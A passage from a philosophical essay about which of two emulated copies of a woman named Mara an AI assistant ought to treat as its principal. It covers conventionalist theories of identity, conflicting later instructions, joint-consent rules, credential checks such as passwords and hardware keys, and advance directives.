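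The choice of server is arbitrary, but that hardly matters if Mara thinks equally well of both emulations. If the clinic swapped the two files before starting them, nothing would go wrong, because the files are identical.

### Survival that depends on attitudes

On some views, often called conventionalism, whether someone survives depends partly on her own attitudes or on her society's practices, so Mara's choice could have a deeper role. In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller defend a version based on each person's own attitudes. They imagine Martha, who expects to survive teletransportation, and Phyllida, who expects it to kill her. The two agree on every fact about the machine, and neither believes in souls. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller conclude that each is right about herself, because Martha cares about her mind continuing and Phyllida cares about her body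 continuing.

On Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's theory, an earlier and a later phase belong to the same person if a suitable relation, such as psychological continuity, links them and at least one of them cares about that relation in the right way. This caring includes anticipating the later phase's experiences and regarding the earlier phase as one's origin. The theory resembles Nozick's idea that people choose their own weights, but Braddon-Mitchell and Miller stress that people don't choose such desires at will. If Mara looks forward to both emulations' lives, writing "server one" on a form won't stop her looking forward to the life of the other emulation. The theory also excludes any desires that a well-informed and fully rational person could not have. For example, someone's feeling that she will live on as a dustbin doesn't count, because there is nothing it is like to be a dustbin.

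The same two philosophers had left more room for decision in *How to be a Conventional Person* (2004). They compared persons with nations, which need certain practices as well as people and territory. Most of the practices that help make up a person are settled, and evolution may have built some of them into the brain. For example, almost everyone cares about a future person who will have both the body and the mind they have now. When body and mind separate, the settled practices don't cover the case, and people can decide it "almost at will". The decision may still matter enormously to them, unlike the choice of which side of the road to drive on.

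Mara's crossed case fits this description, so her practice of caring about minds or bodies could help settle which copy continues her. The equal case doesn't fit, because the emulations continue her in the same ways. Such private attitudes therefore give a designation the least support in the equal case, where the assistant most needs one.

*Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* explains that, on the conventionalist view, what counts as a persisting person can vary between communities because their moral and prudential practices vary. If banks, courts and families regularly treated the copy named on a form as the person who signed it, the emulation on server one might really be Mara. But no society has this practice, and Mara's assistant could not create it by following a single form.

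Kovacs's *Diachronic Self-making* defends a weaker conventionalism, on which a person's attitudes don't affect how long anything lasts but do help determine what their "I" refers to. Mara's attitudes might then settle whom she meant by "me" in an ambiguous instruction, but she can avoid the ambiguity more easily by giving a server number.

Attitudes can also change. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* retells a case from Braddon-Mitchell and West's *Temporal phase pluralism* about two societies. One regards teletransportation as a kind of death, and the other as a quick way to travel. A member of the first society adopts the second's view just before stepping into the machine for a holiday on the coast. Braddon-Mitchell and West think that two overlapping people enter the machine, and that one dies there while the other arrives at the coast.

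Braddon-Mitchell and Miller similarly allow an earlier and a later phase to disagree about whether they are the same person, with each right from her own point of view. They also allow an earlier phase to defer to her successor's attitudes. But Mara will have two successors, so if she defers to both, they will still have to settle the dispute.

### One copy for surgery and another for savings

David Shoemaker (not Sydney Shoemaker, who wrote about quasi-memory) doubts that everything people care about in identity depends on a single relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines how different concerns might depend on different relations. Anticipating someone's experiences seems to require a psychological link with her. Compensation may depend on having the same living body, since a child can deserve compensation for harm a negligent doctor did to her before birth, when she had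 no memories or character to pass on. Responsibility may depend on whether an action properly belongs to the person's life story.

If Shoemaker is right, Mara doesn't need to name one copy for everything. Before the scan in the crossed case, she could write that whoever has her body should decide about operations on it, and that whoever best remembers her investments should manage them. She could let both copies read the medical letters and reserve the love letters for the one who remembers the affair. This would suit the injured woman much better than Nozick's rule, under which the emulation could receive everything.

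Marya Schechtman objects to dividing persons up by concern. According to Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, she points out that people don't deal separately with a legal person, a moral person and a family person, but treat all these concerns as being about one individual. This describes ordinary life well, where the bank, the doctor and the sister all know the same Mara. The objection is less persuasive after a duplication, when the doctor may be treating one woman while the bank hears from another.

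These are theories about survival and concern, so a rule for assistants still needs its own justification. The simplest justification is that Mara was the undisputed principal when she wrote the instruction, and that it concerned her own house, savings and papers. An assistant that follows her wishes about next week's shopping should also consider her wishes about what happens after the scan.

### Monday's apples and Tuesday's oranges

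A problem arises when the emulation on server two wakes up and, at 9.05, tells the assistant that she has changed her mind and will give the orders herself. She remembers choosing server one, but that choice was easy when she didn't yet stand to lose by it.

An assistant normally follows the later of two conflicting instructions. If Mara tells it on Monday to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead, it should buy oranges. But Harms lists as an open question why the present has priority over the past.

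One reply to him considers several answers and rejects most of them. The assistant can't obey only the present Mara, because every order is already in the past by the time the assistant acts on it. The reason also can't be that Mara knows more on Tuesday, because people forget things. A student who has forgotten half her chemistry by August can still change her shopping order. If better information were the reason, the assistant could also refuse today's order because next year's Mara will know even more.

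The reply also compares ways of handling a series of orders. If the assistant counted orders as votes, after 364 daily orders for apples Mara would have to ask for oranges 365 times to outvote them. If it always gave priority to the earliest order, she could never correct it. A short delay before a new order takes effect would be acceptable, but a delay of billions of years would not. The reply tentatively concludes that the present has no special authority of its own, but that the later of two conflicting orders must eventually prevail because the principal must remain able to correct the assistant. It leaves open whether she can order the assistant to ignore her future orders.

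That answer seems reasonable when there is only one Mara. After the duplication, though, the assistant needs to know whose ability to correct it matters, and trying to find out leads to circular reasoning.

1. The second emulation's message cancels the designation only if she has the authority to cancel it.
2. If the designation is in force, the first emulation has the authority over the house and savings, and the second can't take it by sending a message.
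3. If the message has already cancelled the designation, the second emulation may have a claim to that authority. But the assistant can't assume this, because whether the message worked is what it is trying to find out.
4. The assistant therefore has to decide who the principal is without relying on the designation. Mara wrote the designation so that it would not have to do this.

The theories then matter again, and they disagree. Lewis's theory gives each emulation some claim to withdraw the order, while Nozick's lets neither withdraw it as Mara. Parfit's argument doesn't favour either emulation.

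Mara could add a sentence saying that only the first emulation may cancel the designation. But the second emulation also remembers writing that sentence, and may claim to cancel it as well. A further sentence forbidding this would have the same problem.

The assistant might avoid choosing between the emulations by treating both as Mara and obeying whichever wrote last. If the second emulation then cancels the sale of the house at 9.05, the first can restore it at 9.10, and they can keep reversing each other. Each can correct the assistant whenever she likes, but neither controls it. If a buyer's offer expires at noon, the result depends on who sends the last message before then, and both will probably plan to write at 11.59 because they think so much alike.

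### Making the choice last

Mara could slow this down by allowing only one change every 30 days, or about twelve a year. Simply delaying each change by 30 days would achieve little, because messages sent five minutes apart would still take effect five minutes apart. Even with a limit on how often changes could be made, the assistant would need to know whose request for a change counted.

A waiting period is more useful before the scan than after it. If the assistant accepts only a designation that Mara has left unchanged for 30 days, it has better evidence that she meant it. It also won't accept a different choice that someone at the clinic talked her into on the morning of the procedure.

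She could also require both emulations to agree before the assistant treats the designation as cancelled. This is the most promising rule, because it works without settling which emulation is the principal. When both agree, the principal has agreed, whether that is one of them or both. If neither is the principal, at least nobody with a better claim has objected. The assistant also remains open to correction, since the two emulations can together change anything in the designation. If the second emulation says that she cancels this rule too, the assistant can reply that it already gives her as much power to cancel as the first has.

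The weakness of this arrangement is that the first emulation can't lose her position unless she consents. If she starts sending the savings to a swindler, the second can't remove her. Mara could limit the damage by requiring both signatures for a sale of the house or any payment above £1,000, and by naming an outsider who can suspend the first emulation's authority in an emergency. She should also specify that after a deletion, control passes to the outsider until someone has found out what happened. If a sole survivor could cancel the designation by herself, the second emulation could gain control of the house by deleting the first.

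Mara could also have a technician plug a small hardware key into server one before the scan. The key contains a secret number that never leaves it, and the assistant can check that the key has the number by sending it a mathematical challenge. Mara never knew this number, so neither emulation can reproduce it from memory.

### What a password proves

Ordinary security checks rely on something a person knows, something about her body, or something she has. They give different results for Mara's copies.

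| Credential | Unequal case | Crossed case | Equal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old password or childhood memory | Both copies pass | Emulation passes, injured woman probably fails | Both emulations pass |
| Fingerprint or face | Biological copy passes | Injured woman passes | Neither passes |
| Hardware key given to one copy | Its holder passes | Its holder passes | Its holder passes |

Passwords fail in the equal case because the scan copies them along with everything else. The same is true of the name of Mara's first teacher and of a joke that only she and the assistant share. These checks can help keep out strangers, but they can't distinguish two people who both remember her life. The new passwords that the assistant gives the emulations on the first morning do distinguish them, but only by showing which emulation is writing.

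A fingerprint check can tell the copies apart in the unequal and crossed cases, but it always accepts the one with Mara's body. A bank that accepted only fingerprints would therefore turn away every emulation, as it would if it had adopted a bodily theory of identity. In the crossed case, a bank that accepted only passwords would accept the copy with Mara's memories. Either bank could have such a policy without having considered personal identity, because it chose its security system for customers whose bodies and memories stay together.

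Checking for the hardware key doesn't depend on body or memory, but holding the key is only evidence that an emulation is the one Mara chose. If a technician moves it from server one to server two, the second emulation will pass the check, although Mara never chose her. If the key breaks, the first emulation is still the one Mara named, and the assistant should find another way to recognise her.

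Mara could instead write "obey whoever holds the key". Holding the key would then entitle someone to the assistant's obedience, much as holding a banknote entitles someone to spend it, and the assistant could stop asking who the holder was. This would remove the circularity, but it has a serious flaw, because a burglar could become the assistant's principal by picking up the key.

### Whether Mara may bind a copy

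The key shows the assistant whom Mara chose, but the second emulation may object that Mara had no right to choose for her. Advance directives, in which people state what medical treatment they would want later, raise a similar question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman with early Alzheimer's disease who values her creativity and independence. While she is still competent, she signs a directive to withhold life-saving treatment once she has dementia. When she later catches pneumonia, she is content and says she wants to live.

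If a woman with dementia is still the person who signed a directive refusing treatment, her present wishes would normally come first. Similarly, a man who swore at twenty that he would never turn down a steak doesn't have to eat one after becoming a vegetarian. If dementia has made her a different person, it is hard to see why a directive signed by someone else should keep her from being treated, although the signer might count as something like a close relative.

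Jeff McMahan offers an argument for following the directive that appeals to the good of the woman's life as a whole. Her earlier values belong to the longest and most unified part of her life, so they should perhaps take priority over her interests in the short final part. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with dementia can still value things, and that others should respect those values over the decisions the person made earlier.

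The crossed case is the closest to this one. Suppose Mara's designation lets the emulation decide about surgery on her body, and the injured woman refuses an operation the emulation has approved. By Jaworska's reasoning, the refusal should count as long as the injured woman can still value things, whether or not she is Mara.

Advance directives usually take effect when a patient loses the ability to decide for herself, and the emulation on server two hasn't lost it. Mara's designation therefore gives the first emulation no authority over the second one's own life, including the computer that runs her, her new letters and any money she earns.

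Mara's house and savings are different, because a will can leave a house to one daughter without giving her any power over the other. If neither emulation is Mara, the designation can work much like a will, and the second emulation has no more right to cancel it than the other daughter has to cancel the will.

She may reply that she is not a daughter, because she bought the house herself. But if she is the person who bought it, she is also the person who chose server one. This weakens her objection without defeating it, since people may change their minds about their own property until they have given it away or, sometimes, promised it to somebody. Mara could therefore make her choice firmer by wording it as a transfer that takes effect at the scan, rather than as an order that stands until she changes it.

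On Lewis's theory, this would be a strange transfer, because both emulations would have agreed to it in a single shared thought. Neither could have favoured herself, so the agreement resembles a fair coin toss, and people who agree to a toss usually have to accept the result. However, neither could have refused separately, so the assistant should be wary of enforcing harsh terms. If the first emulation manages the house and the second still gets half its value, the second has little to complain about. But if the terms leave her without even the money for her computer, the assistant should keep paying for it while an arbitrator reviews the terms.
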